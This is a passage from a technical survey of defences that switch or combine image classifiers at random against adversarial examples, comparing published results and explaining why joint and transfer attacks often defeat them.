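Here hᵤ is the fooling rate of attack u on the network it fools most, and lᵤ is its rate on the network it fools least. The fraction is close to 1 if the attack fools one network badly and leaves another almost untouched, and close to 0 if a strong attack affects all networks alike. The set's score is the lowest value for any attack. For the digit networks, the lowest value comes from the attack built on the convolutional network, which fooled it 88.37% of the time and fooled the least affected network 63.63% of the time:

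$$\delta = \frac{88.37 - 63.63 + 1}{88.37 + 1} \approx 0.29.$$

The score for the ImageNet networks was also low, at 0.34, although the published fooling rates seem to imply about 0.40. The digit networks' weaknesses were not very different, even though the three networks had quite different designs.

The measure is flawed because it depends only on the most and least affected networks. If every attack fooled two out of three networks completely and never fooled the third, δ would be 1, but a network chosen uniformly at random would still be fooled two-thirds of the time. The average attack success rate across the set is a better guide for an operator who chooses uniformly.

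### When switching is worse than one model

Choosing a model at random can also increase the failure rate if the set includes weak models. Sengupta and colleagues trained the three digit networks on FGSM examples, then tested them against a stronger attack, by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that fools a model. It fooled the convolutional network 20% of the time, the plain one 10% and the recurrent one 40%. Picking one of the three with equal probability therefore failed about 23% of the time (the published figure is 24%), which is worse than using the convolutional network alone.

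The stronger attack was run on only 20 images, so this gap amounts to less than one image. But the principle doesn't depend on the gap. When models are chosen uniformly, an attack's success rate is its average over the set, which is higher than its rate against the most resistant model unless all the models are equally vulnerable. Choosing models with suitable unequal probabilities avoids this problem. At the published rates, using the convolutional network about 60% of the time, the plain one 40% and the recurrent one never would limit every attack to a success rate of about 16%. The best mixture can't do worse than the best single model against the attacks in the table, because the operator could use that model alone, but it can do worse against an attack that wasn't included.

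### What changes, and when

Later designs differ in what they change and how often. *MulDef* (Srisakaokul, Yang and colleagues, 2018) draws a whole network at random for each query, as MTDeep does. *Block Switching* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) draws only part of a network. Morphence, which *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) describes in two versions, replaces its whole pool of models after a set number of queries. Song and colleagues' fMTD trains new models on each device. *What's in the box?!* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2021) trains a set of models together and puts a different one on each device.

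| Design | What changes | When | Models in the set | Models run per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTDeep | the network | every query | 3 or 6 | 1 |
| MulDef | the network | every query | 5 | 1 |
| Block Switching | the lower layers | every query | up to 9 | 1 |
| Morphence | the whole pool | every 1,000 queries | 10 | up to 10 |
| fMTD | the models on one device | whenever the device retrains | 20 | 3 to 20 |
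| Disjoint models | the model from device to device | at release, or in stages | 3 to 8 | 1 |

### A new draw for each query

MulDef builds its set of models one at a time. The first is an ordinary network. Each later one has the same design and trains on the original images plus adversarial examples made against every earlier model. Srisakaokul and colleagues first tried using examples made against only the previous model, but most attacks then fooled two or three of the five models. When they used examples made against all earlier models, most attacks fooled one model or none.

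When each of the five models was attacked separately with PGD, switching raised accuracy under the most damaging attack from almost nothing to 73.5% on handwritten digits (ε = 0.3), and from 15.2% to 55.9% on CIFAR-10 (ε = 0.05). Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by three points. When the attack raised the loss of all five models at once, accuracy was only about 22% on both datasets.

Switching protects less when one adversarial example fools several of the models. In the FGSM tests on CIFAR-10, an adversarial example fooled 2.47 of the five models on average, so a random draw should pick a fooled model 49% of the time, giving an accuracy of about 51%. The measured accuracy was 50%. Adding models stopped helping somewhere between seven and ten, because the new ones shared too many weaknesses with those already in the set.

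How well a set of models resists attack also depends on which adversarial examples are used to build it. A set of digit models built with FGSM examples kept 69% accuracy against the Carlini–Wagner attack, but one built with Carlini–Wagner examples kept only 15% against FGSM, not much better than the 11% of an undefended network.

Block Switching takes less storage than switching between whole networks. Wang and colleagues trained five networks from different random starting weights and kept only the lower layers of each as parallel "channels". They then trained one new set of upper layers to work with all five channels. Each input passes through one randomly chosen channel and the shared upper layers, so the defence takes no more computation per input than a single network.

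The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded every time on the ordinary network. Five channels reduced its success rate to 21.0% on handwritten digits and 22.2% on CIFAR-10. Nine channels reduced it to 12.1%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. These rates are close to one in five and one in nine, as expected if each attack worked on one channel and rarely on any other. Choosing among a given number of channels at random can do little better than this.

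The figures may overstate the strength of the defence for two reasons. An attack counted as a success only if the network gave the particular wrong label the attacker wanted, so other mistakes don't appear in the figures. The attack also seems to have used the gradient of only one random channel at each step, whereas Athalye and colleagues had already broken other randomised defences by averaging the gradient over many draws.

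### Replacing the pool over time

If the pool of models never changes, an attacker who makes enough queries could work out how many models it contains and how each one behaves. Morphence is meant to prevent this by discarding the whole pool first.

Amich and colleagues make each pool of ten models from one base network. They add random noise to the base network's weights and retrain each noisy copy on its own version of the training images, for example rotated or shifted ones. They then adversarially train some of the copies. In the first version of Morphence, all ten models process each input and the system returns the most confident answer. The second version uses a detector to flag inputs that look unlike the training data. It sends flagged inputs to the adversarially trained models and all other inputs to the remaining models.

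The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when nine of the ten models are adversarially trained and the detector uses the more sensitive of two settings. SPSA is a black-box attack that sends the system many slightly different versions of an image and uses the responses to work out which changes help to fool it.

| Input | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network | Morphence-1.0 | Morphence-2.0 |
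|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.6% | 75.4% | 82.7% | 79.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.3% | 1.3% | 40.9% | 44.7% |
| FGSM | 20.0% | 36.6% | 38.8% | 46.8% |
| PGD | 10.1% | 14.5% | 10.3% | 52.0% |
| SPSA | 39.0% | 59.1% | 62.8% | 75.1% |

The first version of the switching system gave no protection against PGD. It chose the most confident model's answer, and for almost all PGD images that came from the one model without adversarial training, which was wrong. This rule is risky because an attack can raise confidence in the wrong label. The detector fixed the problem, but none of the attacks tried to evade it.

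These tests are also less demanding than they look, because Amich and colleagues built the three white-box attacks against the base network, which was not in the pool. The results therefore mostly measure how well attacks carry over from one network to its modified copies. The perturbation budget of 0.3 was severe, however, at nearly ten times the usual one for CIFAR-10. Only SPSA attacked the pool itself, and against that attack the first version was less than four points better than a single adversarially trained network.

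To test renewal, Amich and colleagues developed SPSA attacks against one pool of models and replayed the successful ones on the next four pools. About 87% of these attacks no longer worked on handwritten digits, but only about 21% stopped working on CIFAR-10.

The operator can't renew the pool as often as it likes, because building a new one takes time. If building takes T seconds, answering a query takes q seconds and K pools are waiting in reserve, each pool has to answer at least T/(Kq) queries, or the reserve will run out. For example, with an hour to build a pool, a tenth of a second per query and four pools in reserve, each pool must last for 9,000 queries. Even 1,000 queries per pool, the number used in the tests, may be too many, because recent black-box attacks often need fewer, and an attacker who sends most of the traffic could finish before the pool changes.

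### Different models on different devices

The designs so far protect a service that answers many queries. A car or phone poses a different problem because an attacker can own one and take it apart. Song and colleagues assume that the attacker has the manufacturer's model and its training data, and knows exactly how the defence works. The attacker lacks only the random numbers that each car generates for itself.

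When a car has computing power to spare, for instance while it charges overnight, fMTD makes 20 new models, each by randomly changing the weights of the factory model and retraining the result. Producing 20 models that recognise road signs took about 45 minutes on a small computing board made for such systems. Retraining from the factory model took as few as a quarter of the passes through the data needed to train from scratch.

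Song and colleagues then built Carlini–Wagner attacks that fooled the factory model every time. The same attacks fooled one new model trained from scratch 6.7% of the time on handwritten digits, 17.3% on CIFAR-10 and 7.2% on German road signs. With 20 retrained models voting, the defence classified about 98% of attacked inputs correctly on both CIFAR-10 and the road signs.

Disagreement among the models can also signal an attack. When the road-sign system asked the driver to identify any sign on which the models disagreed too much, nearly all attacks failed, and the driver had to step in for about one clean sign in 25. The system can also run its models one after another and stop once they agree, which reduced the average number of models run to between 3 and 8, depending on the setting. These results are for attacks that made very small changes. Attacks with larger changes carried over to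 the new models more often.

Abdelnabi and Fritz looked for a way to make the models differ in their weaknesses on purpose. They train all the models in a set together and add a penalty whenever an attack on one model hurts another:

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j \ne i} \max\big(J_i(x + \epsilon\,\nabla_x J_j,\, y) - J_i(x, y),\; 0\big).$$

Jᵢ is the loss of model i. The term in brackets is the increase in that loss when an attacker moves the image in the direction that most harms model j. Training pushes this increase towards zero for every pair of models. This does not protect a model from attacks built against that same model.

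The results below are for CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD with ε = 0.031. The "same model" column is derived from the other published averages.

| Set of models | Clean accuracy | Attack on the same model | Attack from another model | Average over the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 adversarially trained | 85.2% | about 45.5% | 59.0% | 54.5% |
| 3 disjoint | 94.1% | about 0% | 95.8% | 63.9% |
| 8 disjoint | 93.5% | about 0% | 89.9% | 78.7% |

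The last column is the average accuracy on a randomly chosen device when the attacker has studied one model from the set. With eight disjoint models, this accuracy is much higher than with adversarial training, and accuracy on clean inputs hardly falls. However, the attack still works almost every time on the eighth of devices that share the attacker's model, though it seldom works on the rest. This defence limits how many people one attack can harm, which is valuable to a manufacturer, but it does little for users whose devices have the model the attacker studied.

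Training models to have separate weaknesses proved hard. Used alone, training the models so that their gradients point in different directions left 21% accuracy against attacks from the other models, compared with 85.9% for the transfer penalties alone and 96.2% for both. Abdelnabi and Fritz suggest that the gradient method relies on treating the loss as linear, although two directions at right angles can both raise the same model's loss.

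They also considered a more skilled attacker who owns one copy, knows that others exist and designs attacks to transfer to them. Against a high-confidence version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, the other models in the set of eight still averaged 79.1%. Results varied widely between pairs of copies, so some pairs must have been much less separate than others. An attacker who obtains several copies can attack them together. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) also explores giving each user a different copy.

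### Drawing several models and taking a vote

For each input, HybridMTD randomly draws four of ten networks, which allows 210 possible groups, and returns their most common answer, breaking ties at random. Tahayori and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, tweets, network connections and heart recordings, with five evasion attacks and two poisoning attacks. For the evasion attacks, the attacker prepared each example against four models at once.

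The table shows some of the accuracies under attack. The JSMA attack changes only the most influential features of an input, and the "substitute models" row gives results for a black-box attack.

| Data and attack | One fixed model | One model drawn at random | Vote of four drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, FGSM | 98.2% | 97.1% | 98.7% |
| Digits, JSMA | 0.3% | 74.6% | 94.9% |
| Network connections, substitute models | 19.6% | 43.1% | 99.8% |
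| Heart recordings, Carlini–Wagner | 52.1% | 50.5% | 68.2% |
| Tweets, FGSM | 19.7% | 21.4% | 22.2% |

Picking a single model at random did worse than keeping one fixed model in 9 of the 28 combinations of data and attack, which supports MTDeep's warning about naive switching. The vote did worse than the fixed model in only two combinations, by less than half a point each. On tweets, however, every method failed under FGSM, with accuracy below the one-third expected from guessing among three labels.

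In the poisoning tests, four of the ten models were trained on corrupted data. A model drawn at random is poisoned 40% of the time, but only 25 of the 210 possible groups of four, or 12%, have a poisoned majority. Much of HybridMTD's advantage therefore seems to come from the vote. Tahayori and colleagues did not compare it with a fixed group of models that always vote, so their results don't show how much the random draw adds.

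Some defences for language models also use randomness. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) describes one by Robey and colleagues, which makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and combines the model's responses. It relies on the fact that automatically generated jailbreaks often stop working when a few characters change. Because this defence varies the input instead of the model, it doesn't need models with different weaknesses.

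### Switching among adversarially trained models

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean inputs, while switching needs memory for the extra models. In *AdvMS*, the Block Switching team (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) combined the two by adversarially training several copies of a small network from different random starting weights and drawing one for each input.

On CIFAR-10, switching between five models reduced the success rate of PGD with ε = 8/255 from 100% to about 25% and lowered clean accuracy by less than three points. Adversarial training alone lowered clean accuracy by 15 points for the same protection. Combining the two defences also worked better than either alone when the attack averaged its gradients over ten random draws, though the 25% figure appears to come from the easier test without averaging.

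Adding models and strengthening adversarial training both had diminishing returns. The largest gains came from going from one model to two, and from no adversarial training to training with a small perturbation budget of 2/255. This favours a moderate amount of each over a lot of one, provided the device has room for several models.

Abdelnabi and Fritz's figures suggest that switching adds less once adversarial training is strong, because an attack that works on one strongly trained network usually works on the others too. Their adversarially trained networks kept about 45.5% accuracy against attacks designed for them and 59.0% against attacks designed for the others. Choosing one of three networks at random therefore raises accuracy by nine points, to 54.5%. If further models were similar, adding them would never raise it above 59%.

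## Where model switching fails

Choosing models at random hinders an attacker only if the models have different weaknesses, but most measurements suggest that ordinarily trained models have similar ones.

### Why attacks carry over

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what decides whether an attack built on a substitute model also works on the target. For a small change of ℓ2 size ε, the target's loss rises by about

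$$\Delta J \approx \epsilon \,\|\nabla_x J_{\text{target}}\|_2 \,\cos\varphi,$$

where φ is the angle between the loss gradients of the two models. The length of the target's gradient measures how sensitive the target is to any attack. The cosine measures how far the two models agree about which changes do harm, and it equals 1 when the attacker has the target itself.

An attack can transfer between models whose gradients are only weakly aligned. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√3072 ≈ 0.018. If the gradients of two models have a cosine of 0.2, an attack built on one raises the other's loss about 11 times as much as a random change of the same size.

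Separately trained models agree because patterns that predict the label in one set of examples usually predict it in another. Demontis and colleagues trained substitute models to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using none of the target's training images and no queries to the target. Substitutes trained on a fifth of the available images produced attacks that transferred about as well as those trained on all of them. The best substitutes were simple, smooth models. A complicated model's loss has peaks that depend on its training set, and an attack that moves toward one of them may not raise another model's loss.

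Switching to a very different design may not stop an attack. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees and has no gradient for an attacker to follow, yet attacks built on other models fooled it on the digits. One tree classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Forests resisted attacks much better on Android malware, where the attacker could add at most 30 features out of 5,000 and most trees did not use the added features. Whether two designs have different weaknesses therefore depends partly on the changes the attacker can make.

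### Measured transfer

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) reports the largest set of measurements, from nine transfer attacks on 181 models. The table gives average error rates on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The defended models come from RobustBench.

| Attack built on | Error of 12 ordinary models | Error of 66 defended models |
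|---|---|---|
| no attack | 6.0% | 12.3% |
| ordinary models | 77.4% | 14.8% |
| a defended model of middling robustness | 26.8% | 21.3% |

The strongest attack raised the ordinary models' error to 98.4%. Against that attack, it hardly matters how many ordinary models a pool contains.

Attacks transfer poorly between ordinary and defended models, which suggests putting both kinds in one pool. Fenaux and colleagues tested this idea as a two-model game. On ImageNet, one attack caused these error rates:

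| | Ordinary model answers | Defended model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack built on an ordinary model | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Attack built on a defended model | 34.8% | 36.4% |

The best mixture uses the ordinary model 21.5% of the time and has an error rate of 36.1%, compared with 36.4% for always using the defended model. Across all 18 combinations of attack and dataset, keeping the choice of model secret lowered the error rate by at most 1.04 percentage points, and in seven it made no improvement. The ordinary model is so weak against attacks built using models of its own kind that using it often would usually raise the error rate.

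The models in some pools do have different weaknesses. Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues (2025) measured how well attacks on one kind of defence work against another in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*. Two adversarially trained networks correctly classified more than 99% of the adversarial examples built against a defence that applies a random transformation to each image. Accuracy was much lower when the defences were closely related. The random-transformation defence classified only 18.6% of examples correctly when the attack targeted a version of it with ten transformations.

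Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, argue against assuming that adversarial samples will transfer between models. They found that adding a little random noise to a network's weights could improve its accuracy under attack by as much as 74.2%. That result applies to an attacker who makes the smallest change that works. Such a change only just crosses the model's decision boundary, so a slight shift in the boundary undoes it. Zhou and colleagues accept that attacks transfer better as the attacker's budget grows, and their defence requires the operator to keep some of the models secret.

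### Attackers with more substitutes

An attacker can also prepare against many models at once. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, built targeted attacks on between 1 and 64 image classifiers and tried them on others with different designs. The success rate roughly followed

$$\text{success rate} = a \log T + c,$$

where T is the number of substitutes, and a and c depend on the target and the label the attacker wants. Each doubling of T therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. Going from 1 to 64 substitutes is six doublings, and it raised success against ordinary classifiers by more than 30 points, or at least five per doubling. Success also rose by more than 20 points against two adversarially trained models, but both came from early methods based on one-step attacks, so the result may not carry over to networks trained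 with PGD.

This is a problem for switching because the attacker doesn't need to know which models are in the pool. A change that fools dozens of varied substitute models will probably fool many of the operator's models too, so switching between them may not stop the attack.

More recent work supports the trend but shows that an attack's success also depends on the target's architecture. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025), every attack tested became more successful as the number of substitutes rose from four to six and then eight. A four-model attack in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) succeeded 78.9% of the time against a convolutional network but only 29.9% against a vision transformer. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, found that attacks built on several models transfer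 well to convolutional networks and less consistently to transformers. A pool with both designs should therefore be harder to attack than a pool with only one, unless the attacker's substitutes also include both.

The method of attack can matter more than the number of substitute models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), an attack using three substitutes had an average success rate of 81.4% against leading models that handle both images and text. With one or two substitutes, its rate was between 60.0% and 74.9%, compared with 46.2% for an older method using three.

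Attackers can also use the target's replies to improve their attacks. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used them to adjust the weights of 20 substitute models, and needed only about three queries on average for a targeted attack. Random switching would make the replies less consistent and so increase the number of queries needed. But if the operator replaces the pool of models every 1,000 queries, as in Morphence, such an attacker still has plenty of queries to use.

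### Attacking the whole pool

An attacker who has the models, or good copies of them, can do without transfer. The attacker looks for one change that raises the average loss over the pool:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\, J_i(x+\delta,\, y).$$

Here pᵢ is the probability that model i answers, and Jᵢ is its loss. The gradient of this sum is the weighted average of the models' gradients, so the attacker can run PGD on it as usual. If the defence has too many random states to list, the attacker averages the gradient over a sample of random draws. Athalye and colleagues used this method, called expectation over transformation, to break the random-resizing defence. The attacker never has to predict the draw, so keeping the draw secret doesn't help.

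A joint attack changes the two-model game from the previous section, in which the operator used model A with probability p and could hold both attacks to 62.7%. Now suppose the attacker finds an attack c that fools each model 70% of the time. Its success rate is

$$0.7p + 0.7(1-p) = 0.7$$

for every value of p. The operator can no longer hold the attacker to 63%, and changing the probabilities won't bring the rate below 70%. Switching is still better than using either model alone, since the attacker could then succeed every time. In general, a joint attack of this kind is worth building if it fools each model more than 62.7% of the time.

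### Whether random choice beats a fixed model

Researchers have disagreed about whether choosing a classifier at random has any advantage over using a fixed one when the attacker knows the whole pool. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that it does under certain conditions. The main version of their game between attacker and defender has two labels and a penalty λ, between 0 and 1, for each input the attacker alters. The defender starts with any classifier, finds the best attack on it, and builds a second classifier that performs as well as possible against that attack. The defender then uses the original with probability q and the second classifier otherwise, where q is greater than both λ and 1 − λ.

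When λ = 0.3 and q = 0.8, the mixture reduces the success rate of an attack that fools only the original classifier from 100% to 80%. An attack that fools only the second classifier works 20% of the time. This gain of 0.2 is smaller than the penalty of 0.3 for attacking, so the attacker doesn't try it.

This argument depends on the attacker facing a penalty for altering inputs. As λ approaches zero, q has to approach 1, and the mixture turns back into the original classifier. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee against an attacker who can alter inputs without penalty. It also assumes that the attacker does not randomise.

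Pinot and colleagues then tested a mixture of two networks on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network made the prediction 80% of the time, and a second network, trained on attacks against the first, made it the rest of the time. At ε = 0.031, the mixture kept 55% accuracy against PGD on the average loss, compared with 42% for the adversarially trained network alone. Clean accuracy was 80% for the mixture and 83% for the single network.

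*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that this test was too weak, because the change that most increases the average loss may not fool any of the models. Suppose two linear models each answer half the queries, and both classify an input correctly with a score of 0.9, where a negative score would be wrong. The first model uses only feature 1 and the second only feature 2, each with a weight of 1. The attacker's ℓ2 budget is 1.

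- Spending the whole budget on feature 1 lowers the first model's score to −0.1. That model is now wrong, so the attack works half the time.
- The gradient of the average loss points equally along both features. Following it lowers each score by 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, to 0.19, and both models are still right.

The average loss is higher in the second case, so running PGD for longer wouldn't help. If the two models' gradients point in opposite directions, they can cancel out and leave PGD with no direction to follow. Training models to have dissimilar gradients can therefore make a pool look more robust than it is. Liu and colleagues had a related problem as attackers. When they averaged the gradients of many substitute models, the gradients increasingly cancelled out, so they had to use methods that favour directions on which the models agree.

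Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, goes through the models one at a time, starting with the one most likely to be selected. For each model, it estimates the nearest decision boundary and adjusts the change to the input to cross it. It keeps the adjustment only if the pool's expected accuracy does not rise. The table compares the two attacks on mixtures built with Pinot and colleagues' method. The attack budget is ε = 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet.

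| Dataset | One adversarially trained network, PGD | Mixture, PGD on the average loss | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The mixture did worse than the single network on every dataset. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probability of using each network under the ARC attack, always using the adversarially trained one worked best.

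They also attacked three networks trained to have different weaknesses. Each network correctly classified about 87% of the attacks built against the others, but almost none of those built against itself. If an attacker could aim at only one network, a random choice among the three would be right about (0 + 87 + 87)/3 = 58% of the time. Under ARC it was right 14.9% of the time. Poor transfer between pairs of models is thus weak evidence that a pool can resist a joint attack. The same caution applies to Abdelnabi and Fritz's disjoint models, whose best results assumed an attacker who had studied only one copy.

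A later theoretical result explains much of the disagreement. In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (2023), Gnecco-Heredia and colleagues proved that, in tasks with two labels, for every randomised classifier there is a fixed one that does at least as well. The fixed classifier may be a new one built from the pool, such as a vote with a suitable threshold.

Suppose an operator has three spam filters and picks one at random for each message. The operator could instead use a fixed rule that blocks a message if at least one filter objects, if at least two do, or only if all three do. If an attacker can disguise a message from any one filter but no more, the random choice lets it through a third of the time. The first two rules block it and the third lets it through, so the rules' average failure rate is also a third. The two rates are equal for every message,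 including legitimate ones that an attacker wants blocked, so at least one rule must do as well as the random choice or better.

This is compatible with Pinot and colleagues' theorem, because the argument about fixed rules assumes that attackers face no penalty for attacking. The fixed rule also has to run all three filters on every message, while the random choice runs one. Despite their criticism, Dbouk and Shanbhag consider this reduction in computation a good reason to keep working on random pools.

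Gnecco-Heredia and colleagues also show that a mixture beats its best member only if there are enough inputs on which the attacker can fool each model separately but cannot fool them all with one change. Suppose an attacker can fool one model on 50% of inputs and another on 60%, and the operator picks between them with equal probability. The average of the two rates is 55%. On inputs where the attacker can fool either model but not both at once, the attack succeeds only half the time, so each percentage point of such inputs brings the attacker's success rate half a point below that average. The mixture therefore beats the better model only if more than 10% of inputs are of this kind.

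### A pool of different defences

Mahmood and colleagues tried to exploit the fact that attacks transfer poorly between unlike defences. Their system picks a group at random from eight defences on CIFAR-10, or five on Tiny-ImageNet, and the group votes on the label. They measured how each group performed under each attack, then used linear programming to find the best probabilities for choosing each group. In the strongest version, the system flags an input as an attack if labels tie for the most votes.

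On CIFAR-10, this version correctly classified or flagged 88% of attacked images, while the best single defence correctly classified 70%. This version's accuracy on clean images was 7.2 percentage points lower. On Tiny-ImageNet, the share of attacked images it handled was 27 percentage points higher than that of the best single defence.

Mahmood and colleagues then gave the attacker the probabilities and let the attacker choose the most effective attack for each image. The table shows the study's main score, which is the average of clean and robust accuracy.

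| Dataset | Optimised pool, fixed attacks | Optimised pool, attack chosen per image | Best pool with equal probabilities, attack chosen per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.6% | 76.0% | 57.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.6% | 46.8% | 38.1% |

Choosing the probabilities carefully and flagging clearly helped when used together, but on Tiny-ImageNet the optimised pools without flagging did worse than the best equal-probability pool. The study left single defences out of the harder test, so it doesn't show that the pool would still beat its best member, which had scored 83.2% and 47.3% in the easier test. The joint attacks covered only two defences at a time because the method worked poorly on three or more. ARC's result against three networks suggests that a better joint attack could do more damage.

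Voting helped more against the stronger attacker. In a version without flagging, letting all eight CIFAR-10 defences vote instead of drawing one raised robust accuracy by 0.5 points in the easier test and 9.9 points in the harder one.

### Repeated attempts

All these success rates are for a single attempt. If an adversarial example fools one of five equally likely models, it works 20% of the time. An attacker who can submit it again gets a new draw each time, and the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

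$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^k.$$

Model switching gives less protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49% after three attempts and 89% after ten. How much protection remains depends on what happens to the attacker after a failure. Someone uploading a banned image can try again, whereas a failed attempt to fool a face scanner at a border may end in arrest.

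The operator can prevent new draws by fixing the choice of model, for example by deriving it from a secret key and the user's account number. The same example then gets the same answer however often that user submits it, so ten attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. But the attacker can now study a fixed model through queries, and once an attack works on that account, it keeps working. An attacker who can open ten accounts also gets ten draws, which restores the 89% chance of success.

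Fixing the choice by input instead sends identical files to the same model. Changing one pixel would normally lead to a new choice of model, so the system needs a fingerprint that stays the same for nearly identical inputs. The attacker can then look for changes that alter the fingerprint without spoiling the attack. Both kinds of fixed choice work best when new accounts are hard to get and the operator limits the number of queries, but neither helps against a joint attack that fools every model in the pool.

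### The cost of running a pool

Switching takes no more computation per answer than a single model, but the memory and training computation it needs grow with the size of the pool. WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million weights and takes up about 1.1 gigabytes at four bytes per weight, so ten networks of that size need about 11 gigabytes. All ten have to stay in memory if any one might have to answer immediately. Training five networks of the same size takes about five times as much computation as training one. Zhou and colleagues suggested adding noise to a single network partly because training a large pool may be impractical.

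Testing grows faster than the number of models, because the operator has to check combinations. Mahmood and colleagues needed 64 attacks for eight defences, one on each defence and two on each of the 28 pairs. If the operator replaces one defence, 15 of those attacks are out of date, and the operator also has to test the new defence against the other 49. The operator then has to recalculate the probabilities, since the new model may share weaknesses with some of the old ones. Joint attacks on groups of three or more would add tests.

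Model switching also makes updates and fault-finding harder. A correction to the training data means retraining every model that used it. The same input can get different answers on different days, so an engineer investigating a complaint needs a record of which model answered. The operator has to protect that record because it would show an attacker which model was selected for each query.

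## Combining several models into one

A combined model runs all its members on every input, so an attacker has to fool enough of them to change the merged answer. In a switched pool, the attacker only has to fool the model that happens to be selected.

### What a vote gains

Suppose an attack fools each of three models on 30% of inputs, and the system returns the majority answer. If the models fail independently of one another, the vote fails when two or three of them are wrong:

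$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 \;+\; 0.3^3 = 0.189 + 0.027 = 21.6\%.$$

If eleven models each fail on 30% of inputs and their errors are independent, a majority vote fails on only 7.8%. If the same inputs fool all the models, the vote fails on 30% regardless of the number of models. Picking one model at random fails 30% of the time in both cases, so only the vote benefits from independent errors.

A vote can also be wrong more often than its members. If each pair among three models fails together on a different 15% of inputs, each model is wrong 30% of the time, but the vote is wrong 45% of the time. This pattern is efficient for an attacker targeting the vote, because fooling two models is enough. Even when the models' errors are independent, the vote does worse than its members once an attack fools each of them more than half the time. If an attack fools each of the three models 60% of the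 time, the vote fails 64.8% of the time.

The combined models' errors may be close to independent when an attacker has built an example against an unrelated model. An attacker who knows the combined models can instead search for one change that fools two of them at once, which makes their errors coincide.

Many systems average the members' probabilities instead of counting votes, which lets one very confident member outweigh the rest. For example, if there are two possible labels, and two models give the correct one a probability of 60% while a fooled third model gives it 1%, the average is 40.3% and the system chooses the wrong label. A vote would have chosen the correct label by two to one. The PGD attack also works on averaged probabilities without modification.

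A majority vote has no useful gradient, but an attacker can attack the average of the models' outputs and check whether the result also changes the majority vote. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), in which Tramèr and co-workers broke 13 defences, used this method against EMPIR, which takes the majority answer of three networks that store their numbers at different levels of precision. With 100 steps of PGD on the average, EMPIR's CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 1.5% at ε = 0.031.

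### Ensembles of weak defences

Combining several weak defences might produce a strong one if each covered the others' gaps. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested this on three combinations. They measured the ℓ2 size of the change an adaptive attacker needed, with pixel values from 0 to 1, on up to 100 test images from each dataset.

Feature squeezing, the first combination, runs one classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. It rejects the image if the three outputs differ too much. Its designers reported that it told clean images from attacked ones with 99.74% accuracy when attackers did not know about the defence. Warren He and colleagues evaded it on every image they tried. On handwritten digits, their attacks changed the image by 4.76 on average, compared with 3.86 for colour reduction alone and 1.38 for no defence.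 On CIFAR-10, the combination seemed weaker than colour reduction alone, at 0.60 compared with 0.95. The most likely reason is that colour reduction destroys gradients, which made the search against it miss smaller changes that would have worked.

The second combination had a general digit classifier and 20 specialists, each trained on only some of the digits. The idea was that no attack could fool all the relevant specialists and the generalist together. To attack it, He and colleagues added up the losses of all the relevant members and targeted the sum. Every attack succeeded, and all the members that could vote for the attacker's label did so, so the system gave a wrong answer with the highest possible confidence. The average change was 2.50, about the same as turning six pixels from black to white. This was 81% more than it took to fool an undefended network, but still a small change.

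For the third combination, He and colleagues used three published attack detectors not designed to work together, and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. The change an attack needed on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 to 0.18. Spread evenly over the image, 0.18 is less than one brightness level per colour value.

Attacks built against one detector transferred unevenly to the others. Those aimed at the first detector fooled the third 96% of the time, but those aimed at the third fooled the first only 21% of the time. The joint attack succeeded even though the 21% rate might have led a defender to expect the combination to help a lot. Joint attacks on pools of switched models often succeed too.

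### Training the members to differ

Later designers tried to make the members' errors more independent through training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), by Tianyu Pang and co-workers, introduced ADP, which trains all members to favour the correct label but penalises them for distributing the remaining probability in similar ways. For an image of a cat, one network might rank "dog" second and another "frog", so a change that pushes the first network towards "dog" should have less effect on the other.

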